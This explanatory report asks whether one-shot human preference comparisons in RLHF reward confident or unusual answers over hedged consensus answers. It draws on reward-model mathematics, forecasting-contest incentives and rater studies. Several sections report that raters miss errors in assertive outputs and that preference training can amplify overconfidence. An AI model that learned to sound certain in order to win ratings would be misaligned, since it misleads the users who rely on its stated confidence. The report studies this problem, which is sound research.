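# Do One-Shot Human Ratings Reward Confident, Unusual Answers Over Hedged Consensus Ones?

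## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots, on people's judgements of the models' answers. In its most common form, a person reads two answers to the same prompt, once, and picks the better one. Developers gather thousands of these picks, train a second model to predict them, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The chatbot can therefore learn a preference that many raters share, even if that preference has little to do with whether an answer is true.

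A person choosing quickly might favour a confident-sounding answer that departs from the usual view over one that cautiously reports what most informed people think. This suspected preference involves both tone and content, and a rater could care about either without caring about the other.

### Four answers to one question

Suppose a driver asks why a car clicks and fails to start on cold mornings, and the symptoms imply a 70% chance that the cause is a weak battery (answer A) and a 30% chance that it is a worn starter motor (answer B). Each diagnosis can be written in two tones, which gives four short answers.

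| | Consensus content (A, 70%) | Outlier content (B, 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Hedged tone** | "It's probably the battery." | "Perhaps it's the starter motor." |
| **Confident tone** | "It's definitely the battery." | "It's definitely the starter motor." |

A consensus answer has content that most informed answerers, in this case mechanics, would give, and an outlier answer has content that few of them would give. A misconception that half the public believes is not a consensus in this sense, because the definition counts only informed answerers. The consensus is sometimes wrong, since three in ten cars with these symptoms have a bad starter motor. Unusual content is also different from unusual wording, which researchers often measure by typicality, the probability that a language model not trained on preferences assigns to a text.

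Words that signal doubt, such as "probably" and "perhaps", are weakeners, and "definitely" is a strengthener. A plain statement such as "It's the battery" contains neither but still conveys a fair degree of confidence.

The title question combines two claims. The tone claim is that raters prefer a confident answer to a hedged one with the same content, such as "definitely the battery" to "probably the battery", and likewise for the starter motor. The content claim is that raters prefer the unusual diagnosis, the starter motor, to the consensus diagnosis, the battery, when the tone is the same. "Definitely the starter motor" and "probably the battery" differ in both tone and content, so if raters prefer the first, we can't tell which difference is responsible. Raters who love confidence and mildly dislike unusual diagnoses might still choose "definitely the starter motor" from that pair, but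 given all four answers, they would choose "definitely the battery".

### How a comparison becomes training

This report is about one-shot comparisons, in which a rater sees two or more answers to the same prompt once, picks the best, and never learns which was right. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's early version of this procedure, in which about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Customers had written many of the prompts, so the contractors had to infer what someone else wanted.

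*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger and more recent collection from the chipmaker NVIDIA, with 40,476 comparisons. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-step scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and justified the choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web to check facts, so "never learns which was right" is only partly true of them. They skipped questions that needed information from after July 2024 and requests for medical, legal or financial advice. The collection therefore contains little of the advice that a careful answerer would have most reason to hedge.

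The result is preference data, in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected answer. Scales like NVIDIA's record how strongly a rater preferred the winner, but Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces the judgement to chosen and rejected before training. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that training only on how answers rank can produce a badly inferior model, however many comparisons the developers collect.

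To turn picks into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer y has a hidden score r(y), and the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))]

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The lead is the logarithm of the odds of winning. Adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change these chances.

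A reward model is a language model adapted to output such a score for any prompt and answer. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the standard method treats disagreement as noise around one fixed preference. The single score combines everything that influenced the raters, whether accuracy, tone, length or formatting.

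Some invented scores show how tone and content combine. Suppose "definitely" adds 1 to an answer's score compared with a weakener, and the outlier diagnosis subtracts 0.5. If "probably the battery" scores 0, then "definitely the battery" scores 1, "definitely the starter motor" scores 0.5 and "perhaps the starter motor" scores −0.5. The confident outlier beats the hedged consensus 62% of the time, even though these raters dislike outlier content.

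In the last stage the chatbot itself changes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model, usually one that developers have already tuned on example answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over answers generated by π, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they become more different. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on, and because without it the model may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

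In OpenAI's set-up, each round ended after one prompt, one answer and one score. If the driver came back a week later to report that the battery had been fine, that information could not affect the reward.

The objective has a known optimum:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The trained probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β), and Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model, so when β is large, the probabilities barely change. As β approaches zero, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the model concentrates on the highest-reward answers among those the starting model could already produce.

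Suppose the starting model gives the hedged consensus answer half the time and the others less often. With the invented scores, the optimum is as follows.

| Answer | Score | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably the battery | 0 | 50% | 38% | 4% | about 0% |
| Definitely the battery | 1 | 20% | 41% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| Perhaps the starter motor | −0.5 | 20% | 9% | 0.2% | about 0% |
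| Definitely the starter motor | 0.5 | 10% | 12% | 6% | about 0% |

The confident outlier becomes slightly more common at first, then nearly disappears because the confident consensus scores higher. Training would therefore produce a model that gives the usual diagnosis with too much certainty, although someone who had seen only the 62% win rate might have predicted a model full of odd diagnoses.

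The formula also shows how training can amplify a slight preference. For any two answers, the trained odds equal the starting odds times the winning odds raised to the power 1/β. If raters choose one answer 52.5% of the time, its winning odds are about 1.105 to 1. At β = 0.05 the exponent is 20, so training multiplies the answer's odds against its rival by about 7.4. OpenAI's 2022 models used β = 0.02, which would make the factor almost 150.

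Those factors describe the optimum, which an actual run only approximates and may fall far short of. Developers may also rescale the reward, which changes the effect of a given β. *Lecture 10* of the same course gives 0.05 as the fixed value in one current open training library, but reports that recent recipes for tool-using agents, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the penalty. The formula does not hold for those runs, though Lambert adds that training on a model's own answers tends to keep it near its starting point anyway.

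### How often the rater meets the answerer, and whether the rater learns the outcome

People who distrust one-shot ratings often propose "longer-term" feedback instead. This can mean repeated interaction, where the same person deals with the same answerer many times, or a scored outcome, where feedback comes after the truth, or the result of acting on the answer, is known. Feedback can involve either, both or neither, which gives four conditions.

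| | Outcome unknown | Outcome known |
|---|---|---|
| **One meeting** | One-shot comparison: a rater picks an answer and never hears about the car again. | The driver acts on one answer, the garage finds the fault, and the driver then rates the answer. |
| **Repeated interaction** | The driver consults the same chatbot every week on matters that nobody ever checks. | The driver returns to the same mechanic for years and finds out each time whether the diagnosis was right. |

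A paid annotator who judges hundreds of answers is still in the one-shot condition. In NVIDIA's collection, the answers came from 17 models and were labeled only "Response 1" and "Response 2", so an annotator could not learn how reliable any one model was. Someone who uses one chatbot every week can form a view of its reliability, but if nobody checks the answers, that view will rest on the chatbot's manner, its consistency and its agreement with what the user already believed.

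Some research studies single interactions with a known outcome. *RLHS* (2025) compares immediate feedback with feedback given after a simulated customer, played by a language model, has made a decision based on the chatbot's advice. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) use two functions instead of a rater to reward a model's stated confidence, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers.

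Learning one outcome may not tell a person much. Suppose the battery is at fault in 70% of cases and the starter motor in 30%. "Definitely the starter motor" is then right for three drivers in ten, who have good reason to be impressed, and "Probably the battery" is wrong for the same three. The difference in accuracy shows only over many cases, which a regular customer of one mechanic sees. A training program can get the same information without a lasting relationship by pooling thousands of answers, each scored against its outcome. Pooling thousands of one-shot comparisons doesn't provide that information, because none of them includes the outcome.

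### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, gives the example of 45% confidence. If a model is calibrated, 45 out of 100 answers with that confidence should be right.

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts answers into groups with similar stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

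ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

For example, in a set of ten answers, five are given with 90% confidence and five with 60% confidence. Three answers in each group are right, so accuracy is 60% in both. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 30 percentage points in the first group and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. Ten answers are far too few to measure calibration reliably, because an answerer whose true accuracy is 70% gets exactly seven out of ten right only about 27% of the time.

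Suppose ten drivers ask about their cars, and seven have a bad battery while three have a bad starter motor. If "definitely" means 100%, an answerer who always replies "definitely the battery" has an ECE of 0.30, and one who always replies "definitely the starter motor" has an ECE of 0.70. An answerer who always replies "the battery, 70%" has an ECE of zero. So does one who always replies "the starter motor, 30%", even though they name the wrong part for seven of the drivers. ECE should therefore be reported with accuracy. It also differs from a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring stated probabilities under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score.

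Words are harder to score than percentages. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. "Perhaps it's the starter motor" can fairly describe a 30% chance, but a driver could easily take it to mean that the starter motor is the most likely cause. When a study assigns numbers to such words, some of the measured calibration error may come from the assignment.

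### Hedging, vagueness, refusal and brevity

A hedged answer makes a specific claim and marks it as uncertain. "It's probably the battery" names a part, and a garage can show it to be wrong. "Cold weather can cause all sorts of electrical trouble" is vague, because it gives no diagnosis of this car to qualify or prove wrong. "I can't diagnose a car remotely" is a refusal, and "Battery." is merely brief. A rater might mark down any of these as unhelpful, and a study that grouped vague answers or refusals with hedged ones would overstate how much people dislike honest doubt.

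The quantity of interest is the hedging penalty, which is how much an answer's rating falls when words of doubt are added without changing its content. Keeping the content the same is hard. A good mechanic, for example, would probably say, "It's probably the battery, though a worn starter motor can make the same noise." The extra clause expresses doubt, but it also lengthens the answer and tells the driver what to check next. Raters may therefore like the answer for its added information or dislike it for its length, whatever they think of the doubt.

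People use weakeners to be polite as well as to signal doubt. According to Ulmer and colleagues, they hedge out of politeness more often with someone of higher status, such as a manager or teacher. A mechanic with no doubt can still say "You might want to test the battery". Other hedges are mistakes. OpenAI's instructions to its contractors, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, include the example of a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail. Under those instructions, an answer should reject the false premise rather than reply "It's not totally clear". A rater who marks that reply down is penalising a factual error, and the weakener is part of that error.

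NVIDIA's guidelines separate some of these properties. Annotators tick a box for an "unwarranted refusal" and rate wordiness, correctness, coherence, complexity of language and overall helpfulness on separate scales. An out-of-date answer keeps its correctness rating if it includes a caveat giving the date up to which it holds. None of the scales measures how confident an answer sounds, so anyone looking for a hedging penalty in the collection would first have to label the tone of the answers.

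## When choosing a winner rewards risk: the arithmetic

Raters who don't care about tone could still reward risky answers, because a comparison records which answer won but not by how much. An answer that loses badly is therefore penalized no more than one that loses narrowly. Economists and statisticians have studied the effects of this kind of scoring in forecasting contests, where entrants state probabilities and the prize goes to whoever is closest to the truth.

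### The closest forecast wins

Suppose two mechanics look at the car from the running example, and each states the probability that the battery is at fault. Both believe it is 70%. Once the garage has found the fault, the truth counts as 100% if it was the battery and 0% if it was the starter motor, and the mechanic whose answer is closer to the truth wins. If both say 70%, they tie, and a coin toss decides. If one says 100% instead, that mechanic wins whenever the battery is at fault, which is 70% of the time.

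The bolder forecast is worse by an ordinary measure of accuracy, the squared gap between forecast and truth, which averages 0.30 for a forecast of 100% and 0.21 for a forecast of 70%. The size of a mechanic's error doesn't affect the prize, though, because a mechanic who loses the contest gives up the same amount whatever the margin.

Saying 71% would beat 70% just as often. The rival would then do better with 72%, and so on, until both say 100% and neither can gain by changing their forecast. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and the other believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they believe has a 20% chance. If they instead report anything above 90%, they expect to win 80% of the time.

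*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who want both a good accuracy score and a win over a rival. They should typically state probabilities closer to zero or one than they believe, so they can look overconfident even when their beliefs are well calibrated. A reader who knows about the exaggeration can correct for it and stay calibrated.

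With more entrants, the contest starts to reward unusual answers as well as confident ones. Suppose nine of ten mechanics say there is a 100% chance that the battery is at fault. They share the prize 70% of the time, so each expects 0.70 / 9, or just under 8%, of the prize on average. The tenth mechanic, who says 0%, takes the whole prize whenever the starter motor is at fault, and so expects 30% of the prize on average.

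The tenth mechanic could also say an honest 70% and expect the same 30%, since 70% is closer to zero than 100% is, but would lose that chance if somebody else said 60%. Once seven mechanics say 100% and three say 0%, each expects a tenth of the prize and none can gain by changing their forecast. Moving from the larger group to the smaller would reduce a mechanic's expected share to 7.5%, moving the other way would reduce it to 8.75%, and a forecast in between would never win. All ten now sound certain, and three blame a part they believe is probably fine, although the ten forecasts still average 70%.

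Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, discuss the same pattern for very large contests over a quantity such as economic growth. When all the forecasters have the same information, their forecasts spread out until they reproduce the probabilities that everyone believes. The authors then let each forecaster have some private information too. Each one's expected prize is

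(chance that the forecast is exactly right) / (density of rivals who would be right with it)

The honest forecast maximises the first quantity, and the curve is flat at its peak, so a small step away lowers that quantity very little. If the step is away from the common view, fewer rivals would share the prize, and that gain is larger than the loss. Suppose everyone initially expects growth of 2%, and one forecaster's own research, which is just as precise, points to 4%. The honest forecast is 3%. In the contest's equilibrium, the forecaster gives the research a weight of 0.62 instead of 0.5 and says about 3.2%. If the research is only a tenth as precise as the common view, the honest forecast is about 2.2% and the contest forecast about 2.5%, roughly three times as far from the consensus. The forecaster still exaggerates in the direction of the research, and a reader who understands the incentive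 can recover what the research found.

A forecaster who wants to be known for having good information, and gets no prize for coming first, has a reason to forecast closer to the consensus. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines the motives of reputation and winning, and finds mixed evidence about which one prevails among financial analysts.

Some contestants do play for the prize. The data-science company Kaggle runs an annual contest to predict college basketball results. Witkowski and colleagues quote its 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, who modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

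In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a five-question tournament between a predictor who knew the true odds and 30 other entrants. The predictor finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts, 16.2% after distorting one forecast, and 17.3% after distorting two. Another simulation had ten yes-or-no questions and 35 entrants, including ten skilled and honest forecasters. Five equally skilled entrants took whichever question was closest to 50% and moved their answer at random to 0% or 100%. These five reached the top five most often, while the skilled, honest forecasters reached it least often, behind even the unskilled ones.

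More questions usually shrink the incentive, because luck averages out. Sempere and Lawsen found much less to gain from distorting a single forecast after about ten questions. But Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that honest forecasting isn't always the best strategy, even over many events. In their example, an expert knows that each event has a 90% chance, while rivals know nothing and say 50%. Over 32 or more events, the expert wins more often by saying 70% than by saying 90%. The expert is so far ahead that only an unlucky run could lose the contest, and milder forecasts reduce that danger. A contest therefore rewards risk mainly in forecasters who would otherwise expect to lose, or who face many rivals.

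According to Witkowski and colleagues, no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly the best policy for every belief. They propose a lottery in which a more accurate forecast has a better chance of winning the prize. With two entrants, each one's chance of winning is one half plus half their lead in score, where the score is 1 minus the squared error. Under this lottery, the mechanic who says 100% against an honest 70% wins 45.5% of the time instead of 70%. Sempere and Lawsen also recommend lotteries, but warn that the payouts are hard to set, because nobody works hard if they are too flat and the incentive to exaggerate returns if they are too steep.

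### More rivals, more reward for spread

A rater who doesn't know the outcome can't choose the winner by accuracy. The rater picks whichever answer seems best, so the spread that matters is in how good an answer seems.

Suppose the perceived quality of cautious answers follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A bold answer has a slightly lower mean, −0.5, but a standard deviation of 3, because raters sometimes find it brilliant and sometimes foolish. These numbers are invented. The table gives the bold answer's chance of coming first.

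| Cautious rivals | Bold answer comes first | Equal share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 50% |
| 2 | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% |
| 7 | 27% | 12.5% |
| 15 | 23% | 6% |

Against one rival, the bold answer loses more often than it wins. Its wide spread helps, since it would win only 36% of the time with a standard deviation of 1, but more spread could never raise its win rate above 50%. If the bold answer were better on average, extra spread would lower its win rate towards 50%, just as risk hurts Monroe and colleagues' expert. With a second rival, the bold answer has an advantage. To beat seven cautious answers, an answer has to seem exceptionally good, and the bold one seems that good much more often than any of its rivals. With a standard deviation of 1, it would beat all seven only about 6% of the time.

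The way developers record a ranking therefore matters a good deal. When the bold answer competes with seven cautious ones, it comes first 27% of the time and last 39% of the time. OpenAI's contractors ranked whole lists, and splitting a full ranking into all its pairs preserves the last places as well as the first. A reward model trained on those pairs would learn that the bold answer beats a cautious one 44% of the time. If the raters had picked only a favourite, and the developers had paired it with each of the losers, the bold answer would appear to beat a given cautious rival in 72% of their shared pairs. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, but the second method discards the pairs in which neither answer came first, and those contain most of the bold answer's defeats.

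### Majorities and strength of feeling

The bold answer's spread might arise because people disagree about it, and a vote doesn't record how strongly they disagree. Suppose an answer reads "Definitely the starter motor. Tap it with a hammer and try again." Six raters in ten find it refreshingly practical and are 1 point more satisfied with it than with the standard answer, on some scale. The other four think it reckless and are 5 points less satisfied. The hammer answer wins 60% of comparisons even though it lowers average satisfaction by 1.4 points, and training can then amplify its lead.

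The opposite can happen when a minority cares a lot. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college in the United States. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority is slightly better off, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

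Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard way of training a reward model amounts to an election by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average success against all the others. For an answer a, from a set of N possible answers, the count is

BC(a) = (1/N) × Σ P(a beats b), summed over the answers b

With unlimited data and every pair of answers equally likely to be compared, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda counts. The scores it assigns need not reflect how much people would benefit from each answer.

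The bold answer wins 44% of its comparisons and each cautious answer wins about 51%, so the Borda count ranks the bold answer last, as average quality does. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings match whenever the variation in raters' opinions has the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every answer. The rankings can also match when that condition fails, as they do here.

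Another simulation covered a case where ranking options by average value and ranking them by learned score give different orders. The options were numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number to every rater, while an option of 0.8 or more was worth twice its number to half the raters and nothing to the rest. The option at 1 was therefore a gamble with an average value of 1, the highest of all. The learned scores followed the Borda count, which ranks this gamble level with a safe option worth only 0.45. Half the raters prefer the gamble to almost everything and the others prefer almost everything to it, so it wins about half its comparisons, as any middling option does. Learning from comparisons thus ranks this divisive option too low, since it has the highest average value. An answer that half the raters slightly preferred to everything else and half detested would also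 come out as middling, which is too high for its average value.

A better algorithm can't fix this in general, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons don't always contain enough information to rank answers by average benefit. They add that ranking by average benefit is also dangerous, because it gives the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences.

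Graded ratings keep some of the information that binary choices lose. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an abortion policy and a traffic policy that might each get 60% approval in a yes-or-no vote. On a finer scale, opinions on abortion could cluster at the two extremes while opinions on traffic stay near the middle. Developers discard that information when they reduce graded ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

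Majority labels can hide a lot of disagreement in real preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered the individual votes behind two datasets. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of pairs, leaving aside those where nobody had more than a slight preference. The figure was 24% in HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. By their analysis, more than three-quarters of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or how to read an unclear prompt. Mistakes in the answers contributed to 14% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. None of the ten causes they list concerns how confident an answer sounds.

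Zhang and colleagues then trained a reward model on MultiPref's majority labels. On average, the model gave the answer it scored higher a 79% chance of winning when annotators had agreed and an 80% chance when they had been divided. Training on every individual vote instead lowered these figures to 67% and 66%, so the model's predictions became less confident but still barely differed between the two kinds of pairs.

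A reward model can output a range of scores instead of a single number, so developers can decide how to treat a divisive answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data in which half the comparisons favored the more helpful answer and half favored the more harmless one. They used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, because a harmful answer can rate well on helpfulness and terribly on harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of the jailbreaks. A model that estimated a range of scores, and judged each answer by the very bottom of that range, did so for 13%. Its accuracy in predicting which ordinary answers people had found more helpful fell only from 68% to 66%.

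### Where training resembles a contest

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developers keep the highest-scoring one to show to the user or to train on. If one answer in eight is bold and the scores have the spreads assumed above, 27% of the answers kept will be bold. Bold answers gain this advantage only if the reward model scores some of them very high and others very low. An answer that merely divides raters doesn't benefit, because the reward model gives it the same score every time.

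Leaderboards can work in the same way, with whole models competing instead of single answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns their votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few favoured companies could test many private variants there and publish only the best. In its simulations, a family of models with a lower average score overtook a better family that entered only one model. If variants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten will average about 15 points above the family's mean, which is enough to beat a typical single entry from a family whose mean is 10 points higher.

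This rewards a company for entering widely differing variants and for getting lucky in the voting. It doesn't directly reward a model whose answers vary in quality, because each variant's score pools many votes. A model whose every answer had the bold answer's distribution would still lose 56% of its comparisons with a cautious model.

RLHF maximises average reward, so an answer earns nothing extra for ranking first. If a model could choose only between being bold and being cautious, and was unable to predict how any particular answer would score, bold answers would average −0.5 and cautious ones 0. Training would then favour caution, because a brilliant answer would not make up for several foolish ones.

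But training also acts on particular answers. It can make the high-scoring bold answers more common and the low-scoring ones rarer, which brings back part of the logic of a contest. According to the formula for the trained model, the total probability of a group of answers grows in proportion to the average of exp(reward/β) over that group. For normally distributed scores with mean m and standard deviation s, this average is

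exp(m/β + s²/(2β²))

With the invented numbers and β = 1, the bold group's odds against the cautious group rise by a factor of exp(3.5), or about 33. The two groups break even at β = 8, and the bold group's lower average outweighs its wider spread only above that value. A real run would show a smaller effect, partly because reward model scores are limited. The bold answers that training adds would also be only those the reward model scores highly, and some of those will score highly because of the model's errors.

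## Do human raters prefer confident answers?

The examples so far depend on the assumption that raters score "definitely" above "probably". In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how real raters respond to assertive and cautious writing. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. The models sometimes received a hidden instruction to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Other hidden instructions were to use simpler or more complex language, and a baseline set of responses had no such instruction.

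Crowdworkers then rated the 1,500 outputs without seeing the instructions. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another looked for errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the language was. Each worker could join only one group, so judging tone couldn't influence the same person's rating of quality.

### Missed errors in assertive text

The hidden instructions could change how many mistakes the models made as well as how confident they sounded, so Hosking and colleagues checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error. The table gives the share of outputs, excluding refusals, in which the raters found a factual error and the share in which the researchers did.

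| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authors found errors about twice as often in the assertive outputs as in the cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found them less than a third as often. The crowdworkers' instructions asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They also missed more cases where an assertive output misrepresented the prompt, for example by changing a detail of the news story it was summarising.

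The reported figures are rough because 300 outputs over five conditions leave only about 60 for each. The 12.5% and 24.6% correspond to roughly 6 and 14 faulty outputs, a difference that chance could produce. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. The cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

### What a correlation with quality can show

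Assertive outputs also received higher quality scores. The correlation between assertiveness and quality ratings was 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Outputs written under the cautious instruction scored lowest, and the assertive instruction raised scores slightly above the baseline.

This doesn't establish that raters rewarded the tone, because good answers might instead come across as more assertive, as Hosking and colleagues point out. They asked how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, which makes this explanation more likely because people tend to find a good answer persuasive. Another of their tests shows that one judgement can affect another. When they paired some prompts with answers to different prompts, raters marked those answers as less factual, although the facts in them were unchanged.

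The cautious instruction also changed what the models said. When asked how to make sloe gin without any instruction about tone, the model Command 52B gave a recipe. Under the cautious instruction, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how ordinary gin is made. A rater could have preferred the recipe because it answered the question, regardless of how confident it sounded.

Refusals are a more extreme case of the same problem. They rose from 3.5% of outputs at baseline to 24% under the cautious instruction. In an earlier experiment with 900 outputs, the same researchers found that refusing a reasonable request lowered quality scores more than any other error they measured, and far more than a factual mistake did. Refusals could therefore account for much of the cautious outputs' low quality. Excluding refusals helps, but it leaves in unhelpful answers that aren't refusals,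 like the one about ordinary gin.

Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that training on preferences makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. Command 52B, which Cohere had trained on preference scores without reinforcement learning, sounded less assertive for its quality. The authors, two of whom worked at Cohere, call this preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other ways. The comparison suggests that a model can earn good ratings without sounding especially assertive.

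### How people read words of doubt

An "assertive" answer might contain strengtheners or might merely lack weakeners. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested the two separately. They showed 25 people in the United States 106 trivia questions each about little-known capital cities. Each question came with only the beginning of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's…". Participants chose between relying on the reply and looking the answer up later. They couldn't see which city the chatbot would name, so they had to decide mostly from the wording.

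Participants relied on answers with strengtheners, such as "I'm certain it's", 89% of the time, on plain statements, such as "The answer is", 86% of the time, and on answers with weakeners about 10% of the time. Plain statements therefore had almost the same effect as answers with strengtheners.

The 10% average for weakeners comes mostly from phrases that express doubt twice, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", which only 4% of participants relied on. The share was higher for milder phrases, at 16% for "Maybe it's", 44% for "I think it's" and 68% for "It is likely it's". The figures for single phrases are imprecise, because with 25 participants each person accounts for four percentage points. Only 24% relied on "It is probable it's", even though it means much the same as "It is likely it's". Still, the range suggests that a driver who reads "It's probably the battery" may discount the diagnosis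 much less than the average implies.

Hedging conventions vary between languages, so these results might not hold outside English. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, ran a similar test with bilingual participants, 45 for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. Participants relied on answers with strengtheners 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They tended to rely even more on plain statements.

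The English figure averages all three groups, so it isn't a fair comparison for the French one. When the researchers compared the same people's choices in both languages, French phrases had much the same effect as English ones. The clearest difference was in Japanese, where participants relied more on every type of marked wording, including weakeners. Japanese speakers use weakeners routinely, so readers have less reason to take each one as a warning.

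Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, studied how confident such phrases sound. Native speakers of seven languages gave a lower and an upper limit for how likely an AI system seemed to think its answer was right. Italian and Hindi speakers thought the most doubtful phrases sounded more confident than speakers of the other languages did. Japanese speakers thought the most certain phrases sounded less confident. But the Japanese speakers in Rathi and colleagues' study relied heavily on answers with strengtheners. The two studies used different people and phrases, but together they suggest that how sure an answer sounds doesn't fully determine whether people rely on it.

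Relying on an answer is also different from preferring it. Someone might look up a country's capital because the chatbot sounded unsure, be grateful for the warning, and so could rate the hedged answer higher in a one-shot comparison.

### Hedged answers in preference data

Zhou and colleagues looked for preferences more directly by counting strengtheners and weakeners in four collections of preference data. Two came from OpenAI and contained summaries and answers to questions. Anthropic had collected the third to train helpful and harmless chatbots. The name of the fourth, Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise, suggests that its labels may not reflect human choices.

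| Wording | Share of chosen answers with it | Share of rejected answers with it | Chosen, out of all answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48% |

Both differences were statistically significant but very small. In 10,000 pairs, weakeners would appear in about 502 rejected answers and 447 chosen ones. If raters had ignored weakeners and everything that tends to accompany them, the two numbers would be about equal. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so the data show no sign that raters preferred answers with words like "definitely".

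Zhou and colleagues also compared the types of wording with each other. Raters chose plain answers 9% more often than answers with strengtheners. They chose answers with weakeners 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than those with strengtheners. If these gaps were additive, plain answers would have led those with weakeners by nearly twice as much. Chance or other differences between the answers must therefore explain some of the gaps, and none of them precisely measures the effect of a single word.

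Training can still amplify this small gap. If a reward model learned exactly the odds of 447 to 502, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 would reduce the odds of a hedged answer relative to an unhedged one by a factor of about ten.

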